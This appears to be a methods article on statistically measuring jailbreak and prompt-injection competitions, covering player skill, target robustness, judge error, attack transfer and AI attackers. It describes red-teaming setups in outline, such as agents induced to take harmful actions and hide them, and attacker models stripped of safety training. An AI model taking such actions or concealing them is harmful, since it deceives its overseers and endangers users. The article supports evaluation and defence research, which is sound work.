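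Learning Factors Analysis is the growth model with a separate count for each skill, so practice at persuasion need not help with disguising requests in code. Its weakness is that it assumes every challenge adds the same amount of ability. At 0.3 logits per challenge, someone who worked through all 30 of Crucible's challenges would have gained 8.7 logits by the last one, which multiplies the odds of success by about 6,000. Replacing the count with its logarithm would let the gains shrink with practice, but the analyst would still be assuming the shape of the learning curve.

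In *Performance factors analysis*, Pavlik and Cen presented their model as an alternative to knowledge tracing. The model has no term for a player's starting skill, so the count of earlier solves reflects both that skill and learning. A large coefficient for solves may only mean that skilled players keep solving challenges. This matters little for predicting the next result, but it could badly mislead an analyst who wants to know how much players learned. *Beyond Accuracy*, which tested learning models on 27 data sets, warns more generally that a model built for accurate prediction may have parameters without a clear meaning.

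Knowledge tracing treats a skill as something a player either has or lacks, which may suit knowledge of a template better than it suits general ability. Suppose 20% of players know a template. Players who know it solve a challenge 90% of the time, the others solve it 10% of the time, and a player who doesn't know it has a 10% chance of learning it after each challenge. After one solve, the probability that a player had known the template is

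(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

Allowing for the chance of learning it since then raises this to 72%. After one failure, the figures are 3% and 12%. Because the model gives every challenge the same solve rates, failing a very hard challenge lowers the estimate as much as failing an easy one.

### Elo ratings and other running estimates

Elo ratings, which began in chess, change after every result:

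new θ = old θ + K(x − P)

Here x is 1 for a solve and 0 for a failure, P is the chance of a solve that the Rasch formula gave before the attempt, and K scales the change in rating. With K = 0.4, a player rated 0 who faces a challenge of difficulty 1 gains 0.29 for a solve and loses 0.11 for a failure. The method updates ratings using only their current values and the latest result, and it does not assume any shape for the learning curve.

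The rating update assumes that skill changes slowly. If a player gains 0.3 logits per challenge and always faces challenges they have an even chance of solving, a step size of K = 0.4 lets the rating rise by at most 0.2 logits per challenge on average, so it keeps falling further behind the player's skill. With K = 0.8, the rating settles about 1.9 logits too low, and with K = 1.3, about 1.0 too low. But K = 1.3 also moves the rating by 0.65 logits after a single result that had an even chance, so luck affects it a great deal.

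Sigfrid and colleagues found the same trade-off in the records of 919 young chess players. They used one game from each of 50 months in which a player was active, and treated official ratings, which were based on many more games, as the players' true skill. The best K was about 0.8. When they used only every other month, so that skill had more time to change between games, it rose to 1.3. They then used Elo only to rank the players, and fitted a normal distribution of skill to everyone at the same stage. This was about as accurate as Elo on the full records and somewhat more accurate on the sparser ones. Both methods took the opponents' ratings as known, but a new competition has no known challenge difficulties unless it reuses challenges from an earlier competition and their solutions haven't leaked.

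Elo can update difficulties along with player ratings, by subtracting from the challenge whatever it adds to the player, but this again confuses learning with difficulty. *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* (Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in Prowise Learn, a Dutch platform for schoolchildren. As the children improved, they took points from the exercises, and in one game the average exercise rating fell from 5 to −4 in two years. One child's rating fell along with it, which made the child appear to be getting worse.

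The platform now changes exercise ratings only in pairs. When a child does better than expected on one exercise and worse than expected on the next, or the reverse, one exercise's rating goes up and the other's goes down by the same amount. This keeps the average exercise rating fixed, so a rise in a child's rating again indicates learning. In a jailbreak competition, the method would work only if the targets' average robustness stayed the same. If operators patched every target in the second week, the ratings would make all the players appear to get worse.

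How players are matched with challenges also affects the ratings. *Keeping Elo alive* (Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis, 2025) shows in simulations that Elo ratings are generally biased. When the system used current ratings to choose each person's next item and also updated difficulties, the ratings kept spreading apart. Keeping two parallel sets of ratings solved this, because errors in a rating then no longer influenced which items a person received. RedTeam Arena draws targets for its players, which should avoid this problem if the draw ignores ratings. A platform that steered players towards targets at their own level would still have the problem.

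A basic Elo rating also has no margin of error. *Urnings* (2021) describes a rating system that provides standard errors, so an analyst can test whether a player's rating has really changed.

Once a competition has finished, ratings don't need to be updated one result at a time. Wang, Berger and Burdick (2013), in *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing*, estimate how each person's skill changes over time, using the full record if it is available. Their model also allows for results that remain dependent once skill is known, and for item difficulties known only approximately. It would suit a log like Crucible's, where some users return over many months, but the median user tried two challenges, which is too few to show much about how their skill changed.

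## Comparing target models, AI attackers and separate competitions

Many challenges pair a target model with a goal, such as getting that model to leak a file, and competitions often reuse the same goals on several models. An analyst can then split a challenge's difficulty, b, into two parts:

logit P = θ(player) − β(target) − δ(goal)

Here β is the target's robustness and δ is how hard the goal is regardless of target. This is a many-facet Rasch model, which examiners also use to adjust for strict and lenient markers. RedTeam Arena's rating formula has the same form, with forbidden phrases as the goals.

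The main waves of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had 13 target models and 37 scenarios. Three of the models could not process images, which ruled them out of the eight computer-use scenarios and left at most 457 pairings. The many-facet model replaces 457 separate difficulties with 50 numbers, one for each model and one for each scenario. It can also estimate difficulty for pairings with no successful attacks. Nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios, so those 24 pairings would have no finite difficulty if each were treated as a separate challenge. The many-facet model gives each of them a finite value because players broke Opus in other scenarios and broke other models in these 24.

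Those values depend on the assumption that the terms add, which means that a goal one logit harder than another on one target must be one logit harder on every target. As with RedTeam Arena's phrases, this assumption is doubtful if developers train their models against different attacks. It also fails if a player knows one developer's models especially well. The analyst has to fix two zero points instead of one, because adding 1 to every β and subtracting 1 from every δ changes no prediction.

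### Success by setting

We can test this roughly with published success rates. When success is rare, the odds are nearly proportional to exp(θ − β − δ), so the gap in log-odds between two kinds of goal should be about the same for every target if similar players attacked each one. Across all models, Dziemian and colleagues report success rates of 4.82% for tool-use attempts, 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. Computer use was therefore 0.45 logits harder than tool use.

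The order was reversed on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks succeeded in 1.1% of computer-use attempts and 0.6% of tool-use attempts, which makes computer use 0.61 logits easier. Dziemian and colleagues' figures show the same reversal on Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% and 8.9%), with computer use 0.68 logits easier, although they call Opus the only exception. Both models differ from the overall pattern by more than a logit. The overall gap is a little unreliable because the three models without image support count towards tool use but not computer use.

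The exception for Gemini is based on well over a thousand successes, but the one for Opus is much less certain. A success rate of 0.5% in 12,000 attempts means about 60 successes across all three settings, so the standard error of the 0.61 is at least 0.26 and the 95% interval is at least as wide as 0.1 to 1.1. One very active player with a good template for a computer-use scenario could have produced the Opus exception.

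An analyst could give each target a separate β for each setting, which takes 36 robustness estimates instead of 13. The extra estimates seem worthwhile for a company choosing a model to operate computers, because a single β for Gemini would depend heavily on how many of the attempts were in computer use.

### Attacks that transfer

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and on two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest targets, never succeeded on Opus and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

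A single ranking of models by robustness predicts this asymmetry if we treat each attack text as a player with its own strength. But some asymmetry would appear even if success on one model were unrelated to success on another. Across all reruns, attacks broke Qwen 53% of the time and Opus 2.5% of the time, so attacks from any source would tend to work on Qwen and fail on Opus.

Comparing attacks on the same target gives better evidence. Attacks that had broken Opus succeeded on Sonnet at least 44% of the time, compared with 1% for attacks that had broken Qwen. Attack strength evidently carries over between models to some extent. The same company trained Opus and Sonnet, so they may share weaknesses, but the attacks that had broken Opus also did well on every other developer's models.

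The goals could explain part of the difference. Players broke Opus in only 13 scenarios, which were presumably easier than average. Each attack targets one goal, so the reruns can't separate a strong attack from an easy goal. To separate them, an analyst would have to compare attacks that first broke different models in the same scenario.

The order of the targets also changed somewhat. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest target in the competition by a wide margin, but in the reruns Qwen (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) were weaker than Gemini (45%). The reruns included each model's own attacks, which makes the models that supplied most of them look weaker. This also raises the rate for Opus. Its 2.5% is about 67 successes, and its own 44 attacks probably supplied at least 22 of them, since Claude models' own attacks worked again at least half the time. Without those 44 attacks, its rate would be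 at most about 1.7%. A refit should leave out each target's own attacks.

### Judge error

All these rates depend on a judge, usually a program or a language model, that decides whether an attack succeeded. Let the judge's sensitivity be the share of real successes it accepts, and its false positive rate the share of failures it accepts. Then

recorded rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

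For a robust target with a true success rate of 0.5%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate records real successes on 0.45% of attempts and false ones on 0.995%. The recorded rate is 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and 69% of the recorded successes are false.

The table shows three targets, with a sensitivity of 90% on each.

| Target | True success rate | False positive rate | Recorded rate |
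|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 1% | 1.4% |
| B | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| C | 5% | 1% | 5.5% |

Targets A and B are equally robust, but B looks 0.8 logits harder because the judge makes fewer mistakes on its replies. Adding players would make the analyst more confident in this gap without removing it. A and C have the same judge error, which shrinks their true gap of 2.3 logits to an estimated 1.4.

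A judge can be equally accurate on two targets and still distort the comparison between them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both targets and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The recorded success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge is too strict with the first target's replies and too lenient with the second's. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe kind of reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each target and each attack method.

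False positive rates of a few per cent are realistic. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels on 730 replies. The best judge wrongly accepted 5.8% of the failures in one data set and 3.9% in the other. If a judge accepted 3.9% of the failures on a target with a true success rate of 0.5%, about nine in ten recorded successes would be false. The false positive rate would probably be lower in a competition, because many of the failures there are plain refusals, which are easy to grade, whereas the second data set contains no refusals.

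In 39 of the Arena's 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, so an attack could not count as a success just because a language model misread the reply. In 32 of those scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a language model also judged that the agent's reply concealed it.

A single β can combine the results of these two checks, which test whether the model takes the harmful action and whether it hides having done so. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate was 17 times that of Opus. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those. Opus hid the action in 24% of the attempts where it took it, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of all attempts. Gemini was therefore about 7.6 times as likely to take the action and, after taking it, 2.2 times as likely to hide it.

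An analyst who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate, but for robust targets the answer is very sensitive to the false positive rate. With a recorded rate of 1.4%, a false positive rate of 0.5% implies a true rate of about 1.1%, while a false positive rate of 1.5% implies a negative one. Checking the recorded successes by hand is more practical, since Opus had only about 60, which people could read in a day or two. Checking a random sample of failures from each target would then show how many real successes the judge missed.

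### AI systems as players

AI agents can attack the same challenges as people, so researchers can test whether both belong on one scale. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 70 challenges from Crucible, with ten runs per challenge and up to 100 steps per run. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 challenges at least once and succeeded in 47% of its runs. All 12 models are now obsolete, so the scores are of little use for judging current AI attackers, but the comparison with people is still useful because both groups faced the same tasks.

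Dawson and colleagues list human results for 27 of the challenges, from a smaller set of users than the Crucible log described earlier. These are nine of them:

| Challenge | People who solved it | Models that solved it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| puppeteer1 | 117 of 146 (80%) | 11 |
| puppeteer4 | 44 of 73 (60%) | 2 |
| canadianeh | 10 of 26 (38%) | 7 |
| popcorn | 10 of 26 (38%) | 0 |
| probe | 9 of 29 (31%) | 1 |
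| extractor | 212 of 768 (28%) | 1 |
| extractor2 | 99 of 444 (22%) | 0 |
| turtle | 4 of 69 (6%) | 3 |
| brig1 | 5 of 90 (6%) | 0 |

Across all 27 challenges, the rank correlation between the human solve rate and the number of models that succeeded is about 0.8. Challenges that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too, so a common scale of difficulty would be a fair first approximation.

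It would describe some challenges badly. People solved canadianeh and popcorn equally often, but seven models solved canadianeh and none solved popcorn. No model solved extractor2, although 99 people did. Selection may explain some of this, because people chose their challenges while every model tried all of them. Turtle is weaker evidence because the three models that solved it each did so in only one run of ten, and one of them, Llama 4, succeeded in only 1% of its runs overall. We should expect a few lucky solves among 840 pairings of model and challenge.

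An AI player's θ depends on the software around the model as much as on the model itself. AIRTBench required models to send their code between particular tags. Qwen 32B made a syntax error in 697 of 700 runs and solved two challenges. Its low score may reflect poor formatting more than poor attack skill, and software with looser formatting rules might have raised it considerably.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse. They then measured the capability of attackers and targets with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and defined the gap as the logit of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's. For most targets the logit of attack success rose in a straight line with this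 gap. The median line was

logit(success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

An attacker as capable as its target would succeed on 31% of harmful requests, given up to 25 attempts at each. An attacker one logit behind its target would succeed on 7%, and an attacker one logit ahead would succeed on 72%.

This looks like a Rasch curve apart from the units, but its scale comes from a knowledge test, not from attack results. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their test scores predicted, and later Llama 3 models were also somewhat harder to break than others of similar capability. A Rasch model would account for both results by estimating a higher β for those targets from the attack results.

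The differences between attack methods are a problem because stronger methods had steeper curves as well as higher success. Two of the four methods also did worse than the others overall but better on the more robust targets. A model that gives each method one strength would miss that the best method depended on the target.

A target model's capability poorly predicted its robustness to human attackers. In the Arena, the correlation between a target's score on a science test and the success rate of attacks against it was −0.31, which could easily arise by chance with 13 models. It seems safer to estimate β from attacks than to infer it from a benchmark.

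An AI attacker's training can also skew comparisons between target models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained partly on techniques from its own competitions. Shade makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan used Claude models as targets when training the version for indirect prompt injection, and Reflection AI warns that this makes comparisons between targets uncertain. If the training made Shade more effective against Claude than against other models, Claude models will look less robust than they would against an attacker that wasn't trained on them.

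The same report gives results for recent models on 50 private hacking challenges from Irregular. Most models solved nearly all of the easy challenges and between one and six of the 14 hard ones, and only one model solved the single expert challenge. Irregular's ratings therefore roughly match the order of difficulty for AI systems. The results don't show that the order is the same for people, and Irregular considers it unclear, even in theory, whether difficulty is similar for people and AI systems.

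### Repeated runs of the same AI

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) suggests that ten attempts by an AI agent at the same challenge, each from a fresh start, provide much less than ten times the data of one attempt. The paper reanalyses data from METR, a research organisation that measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes half the time. It fits a Rasch-type model to METR's records of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks.

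Nguyen and Fithian looked at how often all the runs of one AI on one task had the same result. Assuming independent runs, METR's type of model predicts about 60%, but the actual figure was 83%. That model infers a task's difficulty only from how long people take, so part of the excess must come from tasks that are harder or easier than their length suggests. A Rasch model with a separate difficulty for each task would explain that part. The rest comes from particular AIs being good or bad at particular tasks. They allow for this by drawing a success probability for each pairing of AI and task from a beta distribution around the Rasch prediction, which makes repeated runs correlated.

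If the correlation is 0.5, ten runs have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so they give less information than two independent results. A model's 700 runs in AIRTBench would be equivalent to about 127 independent results. For *CWE-bench*, where each agent tried each of 250 tasks four times, the lowest possible standard error for an agent's ability would rise from 0.06 logits to 0.10. Organisers with a fixed number of runs should therefore spread them over more challenges.

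### Linking competitions with anchor challenges

Gray Swan has run the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena many times, and Reflection AI lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. The organisers planned new scenarios and the latest models for each round. If the success rate falls from one round to the next, the models may be more robust, the scenarios may be harder or the players may be weaker. Irregular makes a similar point about ordinary hacking competitions. Because they attract teams of different skill, the times teams take to solve challenges can't be reliably compared across competitions.

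Anchor challenges, which stay the same in both rounds, can connect the two rounds' scales. Suppose the analyst sets the average player's skill to zero in each round. If the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.2 in the first round and −0.7 in the second, they look 0.9 logits easier, possibly because the second round's players are 0.9 logits better on average. If so, the analyst adds 0.9 to every second-round skill and difficulty to put them on the first round's scale.

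The other explanation is that the anchors leaked. If so, the players are no better than before, and adding 0.9 makes every new challenge look 0.9 logits harder than it is. Developers would appear to have made their models much more robust when they had not.

The individual anchors may show which explanation is right. In this invented example, both columns have the same average:

| Anchor | Shift if players improved | Shift if two anchors leaked |
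|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When only a few anchors leak, the analyst can drop them or use the median shift, which is 0.15 in the last column. If all six leak, they may all shift by about the same amount, and the analyst can't tell from the solve matrix alone whether the anchors leaked or the players were better.

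The organisers can solve this problem by writing two versions of each anchor before the first round, with different secrets and different wording. They toss a coin to decide which version to use and hold back the other. In the second round they use both. If players have improved, they should do equally well on the old versions and the held-back ones. If the old versions leaked, they will look easier than the held-back ones. Because the coin toss gives the two sets the same expected difficulty, the held-back versions can also link the rounds if the old ones are no longer usable. A template that works on both versions would still make the players look better, but they would in fact have become better at attacking this kind of defence.

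Anchors also need a target that doesn't change. A company can withdraw or update a model it hosts. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 Preview while Dawson and colleagues were still testing it, which left them with about five runs per challenge instead of ten. Open-weight models are more reliable targets because the organisers can keep a copy with the same settings. Settings can also affect the results. In the Arena's reruns, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time when the model reasoned before answering and 35% when it did not.

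A frozen AI attacker provides a useful second link. Its skill stays the same because it can't pick up tips between rounds, so if the anchors become harder for it, the target or the judge has changed. It can't replace the human link, since challenges like popcorn may be much harder for AI attackers than for people.

### A competition built for measurement

Suppose an organiser expects 240 players and wants to compare six target models on ten goals: four in tool use, three in coding and three in computer use. That makes 60 challenges. The platform assigns each player 12 of them at random, two on each target, and presents them in random order, so each challenge has 48 players. The table gives the smallest possible standard errors, in logits, when players solve half of their challenges and when they solve a tenth.

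| Estimate | Results behind it | Half solved | A tenth solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player's skill | 12 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| One pairing of target and goal | 48 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| One goal's difficulty | 288 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| One target's robustness | 480 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The design measures targets well and players poorly, which suits an organiser who mainly wants to compare defences. It could also detect a target's unusual weakness in one setting. If half the challenges were solved, the standard error for such a weakness in computer use, relative to tool use and to the other targets, would be about 0.24 logits. A weakness of one logit, like those of Opus and Gemini, would therefore be easy to detect.

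Players may dislike having their challenges chosen for them, so the organiser could run the competition in two stages. Players would first work on their 12 assigned challenges, with a cap of perhaps 50 attempts on each. Those who made a serious attempt at all 12 would enter a final where they could choose their own challenges. The final would carry most of the prize money, partly because 12 results are too few to award large prizes fairly. Only the first stage would count towards the difficulty estimates.

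In a second round, each player would also get one old anchor and the unused twin of a different anchor. With six pairs, 40 players would attempt each anchor and each twin. If twins typically differ in difficulty by 0.5 logits, the average difference between the old anchors and their twins would have a standard error of about 0.27. A leak that made the old anchors 0.9 logits easier would be easy to detect.

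The log should keep every attempt in full, including:

- the player, the team, the time and any AI assistance
- the exact version and settings of the target
- the prompt, the reply and any actions the agent took
- the result of each check the judge made, and not just the final verdict

Logs this detailed are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyse. The organiser should also rerun each successful attack several times. Dziemian and colleagues could run each attack only once per model, and they list this as a limitation.

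### Checking the model before and after

Before the event, the organiser can simulate the design several hundred times. The first set should follow the many-facet model exactly, to confirm that the estimates are as precise as the table suggests. Each later set should add one fault: a template that a fifth of the players know, a judge that makes more false positives on one target, a few leaked anchors, or a target that is weak only in computer use. The organiser can then see how far each fault moves the targets' estimates and how often the planned checks detect it. If a fault could reverse the order of two targets without any check detecting it, the design needs changing.

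After the event, the analyst can fit the model to part of the records and predict the rest. The log score, a common measure of how good the predictions are, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. If the model gives a player an 80% chance of solving a challenge, a success adds 0.22 to the total and a failure adds 1.61, so lower totals are better.

The data left out of the fit determine what the test can show. Leaving out random cells is the easiest test, because the model has already been fitted to other players' results on the same challenges. Nguyen and Fithian instead left out whole families of similar tasks, dividing 79 families into five groups and predicting each group from a fit to the other four. Their two models had better average scores than METR's straight-line model on all 12 measures. In a competition, the equivalent is to leave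 out every challenge on which the same template works.

To test whether target and goal difficulties add, the analyst should leave whole target-goal pairings out when fitting the many-facet model. The model can then predict how players will do on a missing pairing from results for the same target with other goals and the same goal on other targets. The analyst should compare these predictions with those of a simpler model that uses only the player's skill and the target's average difficulty. If adding the goal's difficulty, δ, doesn't improve the predictions, goal difficulties don't carry over from one target to another, and the organiser should report results for each pairing instead of a single ranking of targets.
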